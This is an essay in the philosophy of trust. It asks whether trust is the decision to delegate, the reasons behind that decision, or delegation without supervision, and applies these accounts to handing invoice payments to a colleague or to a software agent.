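# What Justifies Trust, and When It Justifies Delegating to Artificial Agents

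## Trust, reliance and delegation

Trust is an attitude that people take toward others on whom they depend. It is clearest when someone leaves something important with another person, such as a child with a babysitter or a secret with a friend. Philosophers came to the subject late. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier complained that she had searched moral philosophy in vain for a general account of whom to trust, in what way, and why. Much of the later literature develops or disputes her answer. People now delegate to software some of the work they used to delegate to one another, and they often say that they trust the software, but whether "trust" means the same thing in that case is disputed.

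Suppose Ana keeps the accounts of a firm that makes office furniture. By the last working day of each month, she must pay about sixty supplier invoices. She matches each one to an order, checks the amount and the bank details, and sends the money. She no longer has time for this and can give the job either to Ben, a colleague, or to a software agent that reads the accounts inbox, looks up the orders and makes payments through the firm's bank.

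### What Ana hands over

If Ana trusts Ben to pay the invoices, she is the trustor, he is the trustee, and paying the invoices is the task. The software is an artificial agent, a computational system that pursues goals and acts in its environment with some independence from its user. The spreadsheet Ana uses to add up what the firm owes is not an artificial agent. In *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Chen (2021) treats an artificial agent as a trustee, though many philosophers deny that it can be one.

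Ana will rely on whichever she chooses. To rely on someone or something is to act on the supposition that they will do a certain thing, whatever one feels about them. Carolyn McLeod, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, takes this definition from the philosopher Richard Holton and points out how little reliance requires. Ana can promise the suppliers their money by Friday even if she has real doubts about Ben and doesn't think well of him. Baier wrote that "we can still rely where we no longer trust." Her example is a shop where someone has poisoned the food on the shelves. Customers who have no other shop keep buying there, and count on the new security guards to frighten off the poisoner.

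Delegation is narrower than reliance. It means handing a task to another, who acts on one's behalf and has some power to decide how to do it. Ana relies on the suppliers to send their invoices on time, but they do not do so on her behalf. She also delegates nothing when she sets up a standing order for the rent, because the same sum goes to the same account on the same day, which leaves nothing to decide. Handling the invoices does require decisions. One supplier bills for twelve desks when ten arrived. Another writes that its bank account has changed, which may be true or a fraud. Someone has to choose whether to pay, hold the payment or call the supplier.

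This power to choose how to act, and within limits whether to act, is the delegate's discretion. It is hard to remove entirely. A reader for the journal *Ethics* suggested to Baier that a child who goes to post a letter at the corner has no discretion. She replied that life is full of surprises, and that in Washington the authorities sealed the mailboxes on Inauguration Day. A child who finds the box sealed has to decide what to do without any instruction from the parent for that case. Discretion also has limits, which the trustor seldom spells out. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. Even if she means well, she has acted in an untrustworthy way, because she took charge of more than the parents left in her care. The same would be true of Ben, or of the software, if either used its access to the accounts to renegotiate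 a supplier's prices unasked.

Baier's Tanner lectures, *Trust* (1991), describe trusting as giving someone discretionary powers and being willing to wait for an account of how they used them. Supervision shortens that wait. To supervise is to check a delegate's work during or after the task, with the power to correct it. Ana supervises Ben if she reads his list before the payments go out, or checks the bank statement the next morning while she can still reverse a transfer. If she instead forbids him to pay anything above a certain sum, she limits his discretion without supervising him.

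Trustworthiness is a property of the trustee, whereas trust is an attitude of the trustor. One often exists without the other, as when Ben deserves Ana's trust but never gets it. McLeod finds little dispute that a trustworthy person must be competent and willing to do what the trustor counts on them to do. Philosophers disagree about whether it matters why the person is willing. It is even less clear what willingness would mean for software.

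Chen sets beside the philosophical notions a plainer one from engineering, reliability, which is the probability that a device can do a required job under given conditions over a set period. That probability means little until someone specifies the job. Suppose the software has a 0.99 chance of paying any one invoice correctly, and its errors are independent. It looks very reliable if the job is to pay a single invoice, but its chance of paying all sixty of the month's invoices without a mistake is 0.99^60, or about 0.55.

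### Trust in one task and trust in another

Most philosophers also specify the task when they describe trust, using the form "A trusts B to do X". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of a neighbour whom you trust to water your plants while you are away, but not to look after your daughter. This need not mean that anything is wrong with the neighbour. A trustor counts on competence and willingness, which both vary with the task, as does what the trustor stands to lose.

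So Ana's trust in Ben to pay the invoices does not carry over to the payroll, where the figures are no harder but the salaries are confidential and Ben is talkative. Some of what she knows about him still applies. If he once reported an overpayment in his own favour, that is some evidence of his honesty in any job involving money. But she needs a reason to think the next task requires the same quality she saw in the last one. With the software, this inference can be risky even within what Ana thinks of as a single job. An agent may match invoices to orders almost perfectly, but she can infer little from that about how it will handle a forged letter announcing a new bank account, because matching numbers and noticing a lie are different skills.

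There are rival ways of filling in the form. Baier preferred "A trusts B with valued thing C", which suits the many cases where the trustor cares about some good but could not list the acts needed to look after it. Chen keeps the act and adds a fourth place for the goal that makes the act desirable. In Ana's office, an instruction that names only the act leaves Ben to guess how to handle the bill for twelve desks. If the point of paying invoices is to keep suppliers friendly, he should probably pay it and sort out the difference later. If the point is never to pay for what did not arrive, he should hold it.

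People also say they trust someone without having a particular task in mind. Most philosophers think this kind of trust derives from trusting someone in particular matters. Paul Faulkner disagrees. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his reason is that an infant trusts its mother without any thought of what she is to do. This report doesn't need to settle the disagreement, because delegation always involves a task.

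Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus something more. People rely on shelves as well as on one another, but a person can betray someone who trusts them, whereas a shelf that gives way only disappoints its owner. Reliance alone cannot explain that difference, and the main theories of trust are accounts of what else it involves. A minority doubts that trust is a form of reliance. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* raises the puzzle that people can rely on someone for practical reasons, whereas trust does not respond to such reasons. Ana might rely on Ben because everyone else is on holiday, but that would be an odd reason to trust him.

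### Reasons that justify and causes that explain

Someone who asks why Ana trusts Ben may want to know what reasons there are to trust him, or only how she came to trust him. Maria Alvarez and Jonathan Way, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), distinguish three roles that a reason can play. It may favour an act, it may motivate the agent, or it may explain what she did without doing either. Their example is a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce childhood obesity favours introducing it, and an honest minister may act for that reason. A corrupt minister introduces the same tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks and will profit. His profits motivate her and explain what she did, but they are no reason for her, as minister, to introduce the tax.

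A justifying reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an attitude or act. Ben has closed the firm's books for four years and the auditors have found nothing wrong, which counts in favour of trusting him with the invoices. He also has a slow, calm voice. Suppose calm voices reassure Ana, though she has never noticed this. Ben's voice may do more than the audits to explain her trust, but it doesn't justify that trust, because it has no bearing on whether he will pay the right people. Courteous, fluent messages from the software could affect her in the same way.

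Justifying reasons can also be outweighed. In Alvarez and Way's example, a joke's being funny is a reason to tell it, but the embarrassment it will cause someone in the room may be a stronger reason to keep quiet. Similarly, Ben's record is a reason to give him the invoices even if his workload is a stronger reason not to. When philosophers ask about the grounds of trust, they are asking which kinds of consideration can count in favour of trusting at all: evidence about the trustee, something the trustee owes, or perhaps the good that trusting itself would bring.

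People act on what they believe, and a reasonable belief can be false. Alvarez and Way borrow a case from Judith Thomson in which flipping the light switch when you get home will, by a freak coincidence that nobody could foresee, cause a flash next door that badly burns your neighbour. You ought to leave the switch alone relative to all the facts, but flipping it is reasonable relative to what you know, and both verdicts are correct. A trustor is always somewhat in this position, because the facts that matter most to her are what the trustee will do and why, and she can see these least well.

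### Three senses of warranted trust

For this reason, the question "Is Ana's trust warranted?" has no single answer. McLeod distinguishes three senses of "warranted". Trust is justified when it is rational for the trustor, for example because she has good evidence. It is well-grounded when the trustee is in fact trustworthy. It is plausible when the conditions that make trust possible between them exist.

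Ben's four clean years justify Ana's trust in him. But suppose he has secretly run up gambling debts, and this month he starts paying small sums into his own account, under a supplier's name with one letter changed. Ana's trust is still justified, but it is not well-grounded. She made no mistake in reasoning, and it would be wrong to say afterwards that she should have known.

In a second case, Ben is new, and his last employer has written to warn that he is careless with money. Ana ignores the letter because he went to her old school. The employer has in fact confused him with another man of the same name, and Ben is scrupulous and very good at the work. He pays every invoice correctly. Ana's trust is well-grounded but not justified, and she has been lucky. The good result doesn't make her reasoning sound, and she would eventually choose badly if she kept choosing people by their schools.

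A close parallel is what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the performance-theoretic account, which compares trusting to shooting at a target. Trust is successful if the trustee takes care of the matter, and competent if it comes from a reliable ability to trust successfully. Either can occur without the other. Trust that is both successful and competent is "apt" only if it succeeds because of that competence. The parallel is not exact, because success depends on what happens, while well-groundedness depends on what the trustee is like. A perfectly trustworthy Ben may fail to pay because the bank's systems go down on the last afternoon of the month. For the same reason, McLeod's remark that well-grounded trust entirely eliminates the danger of trusting should be treated with care. Such trust eliminates the danger that Ben will cheat or bungle the payment, but not the danger that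 the suppliers will go unpaid for some other reason.

Plausibility is a different sort of condition. McLeod says trust is not plausible between people who feel only antagonism toward one another. Suppose Ana got the post Ben had applied for, and each now searches the other's emails for traps. Ana may fully accept Ben's four years of clean audits, but she lacks the attitude that would let her leave the invoices to him. She could still give him the invoices and check each line.

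That case involves delegation but, on most accounts, no trust. The reasons for delegating can also differ from the reasons for trusting. In *The Reasons of Trust*, Hieronymi (2008) distinguishes trusting someone to do a thing from entrusting it to them despite doubts, and argues that entrusting can be fully justified even when confidence in the person is not. If Ana will miss the deadline unless somebody helps, she may have an excellent reason to give Ben the invoices, but that reason is not evidence that he will pay them properly.

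Two questions follow, and they apply to the software as much as to Ben. The first is whether trust is the decision to delegate, the reasons that justify that decision, or a particular way of delegating. The second is what can justify trust, and whether the same grounds are available when the delegate is an artificial agent.

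## Whether trust is the decision to delegate or the reasons for it

People often speak of trust as something they do at a particular moment. Ana might say that she decided on Monday to trust Ben, meaning that she gave him the invoices that day. Some writers on artificial agents define trust this way. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, who wanted an outline of trust that software developers could use, describe it as a decision by one party, A, to delegate to another, B, something that matters to one of A's goals. A takes a risk in doing so and expects to gain by it. B may not know that A is trusting it.

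The definition suits engineers. A and B can each be a person or a program, because a program also makes decisions, at least in the thin sense that it contains instructions of the form "if this holds, do one thing, otherwise do another". Trust is also easy to observe, because anyone who can read the program's log can see whether it handed over the task, without having to know its attitude toward its partner.

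### Evaluating, deciding and acting

Grodzinsky and colleagues add that the decision involves some computation about the probability that B will behave as expected. So a program that trusts estimates a probability and acts on the estimate. Suppose two purchasing programs both estimate a 0.9 probability that a supplier will deliver on time. The first places an order if its estimate is at least 0.8, and the second requires at least 0.95, so only the first orders. If trust is the decision to delegate, only the first program trusts the supplier, although both made the same estimate.

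The account in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) avoids this result. The trustor starts with beliefs about the trustee's abilities, willingness, persistence and morals, and about the circumstances. These beliefs determine how much she trusts the trustee and how much risk she sees. She then decides whether to rely on the trustee, based partly on how much risk she will accept, and exposes herself to harm when she acts on that decision. The decision is all or nothing, even though the evaluation behind it comes in degrees. On this account, the two purchasing programs can trust the supplier equally and differ only in their tolerance of risk. In a later chapter, *Trust: Perspectives in Cognitive Science*, Castelfranchi and Falcone deny that trust is any single mental state.

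English uses "trust" for the evaluation, the decision and the act, which causes confusion. Castelfranchi and Falcone write "the greater the perceived risk, the greater the needed trust in order to trust", which makes sense only if the first "trust" is an evaluation and the second is a decision. Similarly, Grodzinsky and colleagues hold that the less information A has about B, the more trust A needs. But if trust is the decision, it is hard to see what "more" could mean, since A either delegates the task or doesn't. The philosopher Lloyd Carr, who treats trust as a choice in *Trust: an analysis of some aspects*, also notes that it sounds odd to say that someone half trusts a person to do something.

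Castelfranchi and Falcone were responding to the economist Oliver Williamson, who argued that talk of trust in commerce adds nothing to talk of calculated risk. They agree that he would be right if trust were only a subjective probability, meaning how likely the trustor thinks success is. They reply with the example of an anxious father whose daughter is out with a boy from his son's school. The father asks his son what the boy is like, how he was brought up and whether he is decent, not how probable it is that the boy will assault her. He has no interest in the boy's artistic talent or the colour of his car. A probability alone can't explain why some of these facts matter and others don't.

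Knowing that Ben is unlikely to pay the right suppliers is also not enough to decide what to do about it. He may be misreading the order forms, or he may be stealing. Training would help if he is confused, but if he is dishonest, it would only help him steal more effectively.

### Delegating without trusting, and trusting without delegating

People often delegate to someone they don't trust, so trust can't be the decision to delegate. A householder whose pipe bursts on a Sunday might hire a plumber with terrible reviews because no one else answers the phone. In Ana's office, a director might order her to give the invoices to Ben even though she thinks he is careless. She might also give them to him because the firm's insurance covers any payment that goes astray. Or, if she isn't sure whether he is careless, she might give him three small invoices to find out.

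Someone who defends the decision view can dispute some of these cases. Full insurance, for example, removes the risk that Grodzinsky and colleagues require for trust. The plumber case is harder to dispute, because the householder could have turned off the water and waited until Monday. Carr sets aside cases in which the trustor has no choice, such as that of a barely conscious accident victim whom paramedics are trying to keep alive, but that exclusion doesn't apply here. The householder chose to delegate, knew the risk and expected to gain, and he still doesn't trust the plumber. The trial with three invoices is just as hard to dispute.

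People also trust without delegating. Ana may have complete confidence in Ben but still pay the invoices herself because she likes the work, or because the bank accepts only her signature. Neither reason suggests that she doesn't trust him. Hieronymi describes a case in which there is nothing to delegate. Colleagues accuse a friend of yours of an important mistake, and she asks you to trust her when she says she didn't make it. If you believe her because she told you, you have already trusted her.

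The last premise in the case against the decision view comes from comparing two delegations that look exactly alike. Ana gives Ben the invoices because he has closed the books for four years without an error. Carla, who keeps another firm's accounts, knows nothing about her two clerks, so she tosses a coin and gives the invoices to the winner. Both women hand over the same task with the same instructions and bank access. Ana's trust is justified, but Carla's, if she has any, is not.

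This comparison shows that nobody can tell whether trust is justified by looking at the delegation alone. It doesn't show that trust consists of the reasons for delegating. When two people make the same decision for different reasons, we often praise one and blame the other without concluding that the decision consists of the reasons. The other cases do show that trust and delegation are different things.

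One could repair the decision view by counting a decision to delegate as trust only if it rests on an assessment of the trustee's trustworthiness. The computation in the definition by Grodzinsky and colleagues already suggests this restriction, as does Mariarosaria Taddeo's definition, on which the trustor considers the trustee trustworthy and forgoes supervision. Carr proposes that a degree of trust is a rational choice only if it matches the strength of the trustor's evidence. He excludes cases in which someone relies on another to test them or to teach them to be trustworthy, because he thinks these are experiments or strategies that merely involve trust. With a restriction like this, the plumber, the director's order, the trial and the coin toss no longer count against the decision view.

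But with this restriction, trust depends on the judgment that someone is trustworthy, and the decision to delegate adds little. Ana has judged Ben trustworthy and given him the invoices. If she had given him the invoices without that judgment, she would be in Carla's position, which is no longer a clear case of trust. If she had judged him trustworthy but kept the invoices because the bank insists on her signature, she would still trust him.

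Ben can't let Ana down with the invoices until she hands them over. That is a good reason to say, as Castelfranchi and Falcone do, that delegation is what exposes her to harm when she trusts him, but it doesn't make the delegation itself trust. Ordinary speech is looser. Hieronymi grants that there is a "liberal" notion of trust, on which people trust to the extent that they risk betrayal. In that sense, someone who leaves her savings with a man she half suspects of fraud has trusted him a great deal. The decision view describes this use of the word fairly well, but we can't tell from the amount she has put at risk whether she was right to do so.

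### Three ways to define trust by its reasons

If the reasons that justify trust matter this much, perhaps we should define trust as those reasons. Ana's trust in Ben would then consist of reasons such as his four clean years and the overpayment he once reported.

Trust can't be the reasons that justify it, because someone can know those reasons and still not trust. Suppose a jealous husband's wife has not lied to him in fifteen years, he knows where she is this evening, and he can't name a single fact that counts against her. He still lies awake, and in the morning he reads her messages. He has every reason to trust her, but he doesn't. People can also trust without justification. Ana may trust Ben only because he went to her old school. Nothing justifies her trust, but she does trust him. If trust were the reasons that justify it, unjustified trust would be a contradiction in terms. An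 infant trusts its mother without having considered any reasons. The facts about Ben's record were true before Ana met him, so they are better described as evidence of his trustworthiness.

A looser proposal defines trust by its role, as whatever justifies delegating. This is too broad, because many delegations are justified without trust. The proposal does fit how people explain themselves, since "because I trust him" is a good answer to why Ana gave Ben the job. But "because we have insurance" is a good answer too, and insurance isn't trust. Hiring a plumber may be justified because he is the only one available, and that isn't trust either.

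Castelfranchi and Falcone come close to this proposal but are more careful. They think an analysis of trust explains what supports the trustor's expectation, and they look for that support in her beliefs about the trustee and the circumstances. They describe the support as only "more or less rational", so they don't claim that trust always justifies the decision that follows.

Pope (2024), in *The Conditions of Trust*, also defines trust by what it does. He thinks trust takes many forms, all of which dispose people to rely on one another. This definition handles all three test cases. The infant relies on its mother readily, and Ana relies on the man from her old school, but the jealous husband can't bring himself to rely on his wife. The definition fits these cases because it drops the word "justifies". A prejudice can dispose people to rely on someone, and Pope accepts that there are racist,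 sexist and abusive forms of trust. He calls his account descriptive and says that by itself it offers little help in deciding when trust is appropriate. It may describe well what trust does in social life, but it no longer defines trust by the reasons that justify it.

The remaining option is that trust is an attitude, and that the trustor's kind of reason for holding it makes it trust. According to Viehoff (2023), the most prominent philosophical accounts begin from trust between people and treat it as one person's reliance on another, with some further ground for that reliance. In Hieronymi's strict version of this idea, to trust Ben fully to pay the invoices is to believe, for reasons of a special sort, that he will pay them. She calls this a trusting belief.

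The relevant reasons are the ones Ana actually bases her belief on, so trust held for bad reasons is still trust. If Ana trusts Ben because she takes his attendance at her old school as a sign of good character, her trust is unjustified because the sign is weak. The jealous husband has excellent reasons for the belief, but he doesn't hold it because they haven't convinced him.

The husband might instead firmly believe that his wife is faithful but have a fear he knows is groundless, like someone who is afraid of the dark. Hieronymi allows for such fears, and would say that he trusts his wife if he puts the fear aside and leaves her messages alone. Hieronymi's view is less clear if he reads them anyway. At one point she says that people trust to the degree that they have a trusting belief and act from it, which suggests that his trust falls short to the extent that his conduct does.

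### Why a belief, and for which reasons

Hieronymi argues against treating trust as an ordinary belief with something added, such as a warm feeling or a special stance toward the other person. She asks how much control we would have over such an attitude. If trust were like hunger or pain, we could manage it well or badly, but the trust itself could never be unreasonable, and it plainly can be. If trust were like picturing world peace, which anyone can do at will for any reason that makes it seem worth doing, people could trust insincerely. We can fake the signs of trust, but it is hard to make sense of trust that is both real and insincere. So she looks for a state that a person enters by answering a question, as people come to believe something by deciding that it is true. The only question she can find whose answer would amount to trusting someone to do something is whether that person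 will do it.

Reasons for answering yes can still be of the wrong kind. Suppose you look back over your accused friend's statements, find that nearly all of them were correct, and conclude that she is probably innocent. You are then treating her like a good thermometer, an image Hieronymi takes from the philosopher Richard Moran. If you turn out to be wrong, you have miscalculated, but she has not betrayed you. Hieronymi regards the possibility of betrayal as the test of trust, so she needs reasons that bear on whether your friend is telling the truth and also leave you open to betrayal. She argues that these are reasons to think your friend is trustworthy, in that your friend can answer for what she says, has good judgment in the matter and means well.

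Hieronymi sees that this doesn't quite solve the problem. A trickster may know that his victim is honest, and count on her honesty as he counts on a lock to turn. He has the right evidence and the right belief, but he doesn't trust her. Hieronymi's suggestion starts from what people expect of themselves. If you intend to hear a lecture at noon tomorrow, you expect to be in the hall at noon. Your expectation rests on your reasons for going, perhaps that the topic looks interesting, and you take it for granted that you will act sensibly. You don't predict that you'll be there from a fact about your psychology, since you can revise the intention.

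Hieronymi thinks we can form beliefs about other people in roughly the following way. Ana considers Ben's reasons to pay the suppliers, above all that she is counting on him, and takes it for granted that he is competent and well disposed toward her. Her belief that he will pay rests on his reasons rather than on a forecast of his behaviour. If he then takes the money, he has betrayed her. Hieronymi calls the suggestion sketchy and admits that it relies on notions she has not explained, such as a belief resting "directly" on another person's reasons. Still, it shows what the trickster lacks. He sees that his victim has reasons to be honest, but he treats them only as facts about her that he can use.

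### Why usefulness is not enough

Trusting is often a good idea even when the evidence is poor. Friends ought to trust one another, a team works better when its members do, and a parent may lend a teenager the car partly to encourage trust. Hieronymi argues that none of these considerations is a reason for which one person fully trusts another to do something, because full trust includes the belief that the other will do it, and a person can hold a belief only for reasons she takes to bear on its truth. The office might be happier if Ana trusted Ben, but this has no bearing on whether he will pay the suppliers, so it can't be a reason for which she fully trusts him to pay them.

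The step about belief needs defending, and Hieronymi explains why it holds. When Ana settles whether Ben will pay, she thereby believes that he will or that he won't. If she concludes instead that it would be good to trust him, she may also come to wish that she trusted him, or plan to give him some responsibility, but none of this settles whether he will pay.

Richard Holton thinks that trust doesn't require full belief. He describes a drama-class exercise in which someone is spun around in a ring of people with her eyes shut, then falls backwards for them to catch. He suggests that she might be very unsure of the others and still decide to trust them. In reply, Hieronymi distinguishes two cases. If the actor asks herself whether she trusts the others and finds that she does, any remaining fear is irrational and she can disown it. If she remains in doubt but lets herself fall because it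 would be good for the group, her fear is reasonable, and she can only decide that the risk is worth taking. Hieronymi calls this second attitude entrusting. Ana had the same attitude when she gave Ben the invoices because of a deadline.

Another example shows why she thinks entrusting is less than trust. You have agreed to meet a friend for dinner, and during the day you learn that all her other friends are celebrating at her favourite restaurant. You doubt she will come, but you go anyway. She arrives on time, and you tell her how you overcame your doubts. She will probably be more hurt by your doubts than impressed by your resolve. If she had left you waiting at several restaurants before, you might reasonably say that you had decided to trust her, but only because nobody could expect more of you.

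Holton extends his view to the accused friend, and thinks that you can decide to trust her to speak sincerely and with knowledge, and that this will lead you to believe her. Hieronymi doubts that such a belief could last. You would know that what produced it had nothing to do with whether it was true, and to the extent that you are rational, you would give it up. The actor who decides to fall has only to fall, but you can't come to believe your friend just by deciding that it would be kind. You can give her the benefit of the doubt and act as though she were innocent, but she asked you to believe her.

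Hieronymi accepts that the value of trust is a reason for a parent to hand over the car keys, but she doesn't think it is a reason for trusting the teenager. Avoiding another drive to the soccer field is also a reason to hand over the keys, and nobody would call that a reason for trust. She thinks the hope of encouraging trust has the same standing because, although it concerns trust, it is a reason for an action. The parent's reasons for trusting are whatever supports the belief that the teenager will drive carefully.

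Hieronymi concludes that the more Ana has to supplement her confidence in Ben with thoughts about the value of trusting him, the less she trusts him. Most real cases are mixed, because people usually have some confidence and some doubt. To support her claim that trust comes in degrees, Hieronymi imagines telling a friend a secret, once with full confidence and once with doubts that she overrides for the sake of the friendship. The friend reveals the secret both times, in the same circumstances and for the same reasons. If she had doubts, she can console herself that she never fully believed the friend would keep it, but if she had full confidence, the friend has also broken her faith in them.

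This seems right, but it supports a difference between the two attitudes more firmly than it supports the claim that betrayal increases with belief. Someone who confided in a friend despite her doubts, as a last attempt to save the friendship, might feel more bitter when the friend leaks the secret than someone who had never thought about the risk. Hieronymi could reply that the bitterness comes from losing the friendship. The argument about usefulness doesn't depend on this point, because it needs only the claims that full trust includes belief and that people can't believe something because believing it would be useful.

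### A model with layers

*In AI We Trust Incrementally* (Ferrario, Loi and Viganò, 2019) builds trust up in layers, only one of which requires reasons, rather than giving a single account for both the infant and the accountant. Its model specifies a trustor, a trustee, an action, the action's goal and a context. It also depends on a notion of control, which means gathering or processing further information about whether the trustee is reliable. Control in this sense is broader than supervision, because it includes checking someone's references before the work begins.

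The basic layer is simple trust. Ana has simple trust in Ben if she is willing to rely on him to pay the invoices and plans to do so without further control. She need not believe anything about his character or abilities. She may have no time to assess them, as when a new colleague has to take over a task within the hour, or she may be unable to. The model's clearest case is a small child, who can't plausibly be said to have a view about anyone's trustworthiness.

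The authors then define trustworthiness. Ben is trustworthy if he has properties that are objective reasons for Ana to rely on him without control. Reflective trust is the belief that he is trustworthy in this sense, and its strength is her confidence in that belief. The belief may be false, and it may rest on bad reasons. When Ana both holds the belief and is willing to rely on Ben without checking, she has paradigmatic trust, which the authors think is what most people have in mind when they speak of trust. The two basic layers can come apart, which gives four combinations:

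| | Believes the trustee trustworthy | Does not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| **Willing to rely without control** | Paradigmatic trust: a project manager and a consultant with a long record of good work | Simple trust alone: a small child and its mother |
| **Not willing** | Reflective trust alone: two co-workers whose countries have been at war | No trust: a consultant and an untried junior |

The case of the co-workers closely resembles that of the jealous husband. Each co-worker has concluded from their work together that the other deserves trust, but neither can overcome a suspicion that comes from history. Ferrario and colleagues call this a deviant form of trust and think that unconscious sexism or racism can also produce it. A second deviant form, in their view, is relying on someone without control and without believing them trustworthy. They hypothesize, but do not test, that real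 people have both forms.

A person can have different layers of trust in the same software for different goals. In the paper's main example, a data scientist helps build a system that makes predictions about a company's customers. She understands how it works, so she can have paradigmatic trust in it to make reliable predictions. She doesn't know whether it will also serve the company's business goals, so she may have only simple trust in it to do that. Most customers know too little about either matter to form more than a weak belief, which they may base on the brand's reputation.

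The model explains the cases of the infant and the husband better than any account with a single ingredient. Ferrario and colleagues distinguish epistemic reasons, which concern the strength of the evidence, from pragmatic ones, which concern what the trustor stands to gain by relying. The model's weak point is that it allows pragmatic reasons to make a trustee trustworthy. On their account, a good babysitter is trustworthy for everyone, while an unknown one is "relatively" trustworthy for a family deep in debt that desperately needs somebody to look after the child. Likewise, a cheap and inaccurate AI system is relatively trustworthy for a company that must cut costs and has no better option.

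By this standard, the bad plumber becomes trustworthy once the others can't be reached, even though he hasn't changed and the householder has no new reason to expect a good repair. Hieronymi's distinction describes the case better. The debt-ridden family has a strong reason to hire the babysitter, and they entrust the child to her, but their debts aren't a reason to believe she will take good care of the child. Ferrario and colleagues seem uneasy about relative trustworthiness themselves. They say that it is not a meaningful moral goal, and that people may reasonably feel guilty about ending up in a situation where such trust is rational for them.

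Ferrario's later work moves further from Hieronymi. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* treats trust in an AI system as a measure of how efficient it is to rely on the system appropriately, given what the user spends on monitoring it. The paper accepts that, on this view, wherever there is reliance there is also trust. This measure may help a company decide how many checks to pay for, but it gives up the distinction between trusting the plumber and merely hiring him, which an account of justified trust has to explain.

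### What survives

Of the three ways to define trust by its reasons, only Hieronymi's fits the test cases, as an account of trusting someone to do a particular thing. Trust of this kind is confidence that the trustee will do that thing, based on reasons that the trustor takes to show that the trustee is trustworthy. This definition separates what justifies trust from what justifies delegation. Insurance, a deadline or a director's order can justify Ana in giving Ben the invoices, but only facts about Ben can justify her in trusting him with them.

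The account leaves out infants. Carr's does too, since he restricts his analysis to agents that can decide to trust, and he puts "trust" in quotation marks when he mentions newborns. Hieronymi says that trust in people generally is not her topic, but she suggests that it may start as a default and need support only after some experience has damaged it. People likewise need no special reason to take their own reasons as a guide to what they will do, so long as nothing counts against it. Carr rejects such defaults. He thinks it is a mistake to believe someone is trustworthy merely because there is no evidence to the contrary. Hieronymi's suggestion also works better for an adult who has never had cause to doubt anyone than for a newborn, who has no conception of another person's reasons. It seems better to treat the newborn's simple trust as a distinct and more basic attitude that is not open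 to justification.

Adopting this account also means correcting much of ordinary speech. Many people who say they decided to trust someone were in doubt and decided to take a risk. On Hieronymi's view, they trusted only as far as they believed. The correction is worth making when asking what justifies trust, because it keeps people from presenting a good reason to take a risk as evidence about the trustee.

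The greatest difficulty is distinguishing a trusting belief from the kind of belief we form by reading a thermometer. Hieronymi does so by appealing to the trustee's own reasons, especially the reason the trustor gives him by counting on him. Ana can think of Ben as having such reasons. But if she is confident in the software only because of its record of correct payments, she is treating it like a thermometer, even if that record is good evidence. To trust it in Hieronymi's sense, she would have to think that her counting on it gives it a reason to pay.

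## Trust as delegation without supervision

On a third view, trust is a way of delegating in which the trustor leaves the trustee unsupervised, rather than the decision to delegate or the reasons for it. Ana trusts Ben, on this view, when she gives him the invoices and gets on with something else instead of reading every line of his list before the money goes out.

### A model of trust between programs

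Taddeo, in *Modelling trust in artificial agents* (2010), develops this view for programs that deal only with other programs. She calls trust in digital settings "e-trust". People trust for many reasons that are hard to observe, whereas a program's criteria for trusting come from its designer or from rules the designer gave it. She also assumes the programs are fully rational, so each picks whatever best serves its goals given its information.

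Suppose Ana's firm has a purchasing program that orders timber from sellers' programs. It calculates what share of a seller's past orders arrived on time. Taddeo defines an agent's trustworthiness as this ratio of successful actions to all the actions it has performed toward a similar goal. The purchasing program then compares the ratio with a threshold, which either the designer fixes or the programs derive from the system's average performance. Taddeo sets the threshold above that average, and it must also be high enough that trusting a seller is less risky than doing the job alone.

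In the invented figures below, the average ratio is 0.90. If the program booked its own lorry, the timber would arrive on time in 80% of cases. A threshold of 0.92 meets both conditions.

| Seller | Orders on time | Ratio | Above 0.92? | Share of resources spent on checking (x) | Level of trust (y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 190 of 200 | 0.95 | Yes | 0.10 | 0.512 |
| Birch | 51 of 60 | 0.85 | No | 0.70 | −0.064 |
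| Cedar | None yet | None | Not assessed | 0.50 | 0 |

The program selects Alder and barely monitors the order. If Alder runs out of stock, the program may still buy from Birch, but it will track the lorry closely. It can also deal with Cedar, though it can't trust Cedar yet. Taddeo compares such a pair to Crusoe and Friday, who at first interact without trust and develop it as results come in. Alder's record can come from dealings with other buyers, because every agent in the system can consult it. But the record supports trust only in Alder's deliveries, not in its handling of customers' data.

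The last column comes from Taddeo's equation for the level of trust, y = (1 − 2x)³, where x is the share of its resources that the trustor uses to supervise or replace the trustee. A program that uses none has a trust level of 1, and one that uses all of them has a level of −1, which is complete distrust. The exponent represents other influences, such as urgency and how friendly the setting is. Taddeo would use a higher odd exponent in a friendlier setting. An exponent of 5 lowers Alder's level from 0.512 to 0.328, because the same amount of checking is a stronger sign of doubt where there is less to fear. Taddeo doesn't derive the equation from anything more basic. Nothing about buying timber implies that using half of a program's resources is neutral between trust and distrust, so the ranking of the three sellers means more than the numbers.

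### Trust and its justification in Taddeo's model

Taddeo writes a purchase as P(A, B, g), meaning that buyer A buys good g from seller B. The purchase can happen with or without trust. When A chooses B for its trustworthiness and so spends less effort, the purchase has the property of e-trust, which she writes as T(P(A, B, g)). She calls this a second-order property because it belongs to a relation between the agents and not to the agents themselves.

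She argues that if trust were a relation T(A, B) directly between two agents, a buyer who trusted an eBay seller would trust them with everything, even to be a good lawyer or astronaut. This is a good argument against a two-place relation, but not against the ordinary form "A trusts B to do X", which already includes the task and still treats trust as a first-order relation. Her more distinctive claim is that trust changes how a purchase or a delegation goes.

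In the model, trust is separate from its grounds. Alder's ratio of 0.95 justifies the program in taking the risk, and the trust is the saving of effort that follows. If Alder had the same ratio but never found a buyer, the ground would exist without any trust.

Trust can also rest on poor grounds. Taddeo describes two bank customers who leave their bills to the bank and never check. One has read reviews, met an employee and seen every bill paid so far. The other picked a bank indiscriminately because he doesn't want to think about bills. Taddeo says both trust the bank but differ in how they assessed it and in what they gain.

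The careless customer is a problem for her, however. Her general definition requires the trustor to consider the trustee trustworthy, but she describes this customer as someone who would rather take a high risk than worry about whether the bank is trustworthy. If he trusts the bank anyway, leaving it unsupervised is enough for trust. If he doesn't, something other than the lack of supervision makes the other customer's delegation a case of trust.

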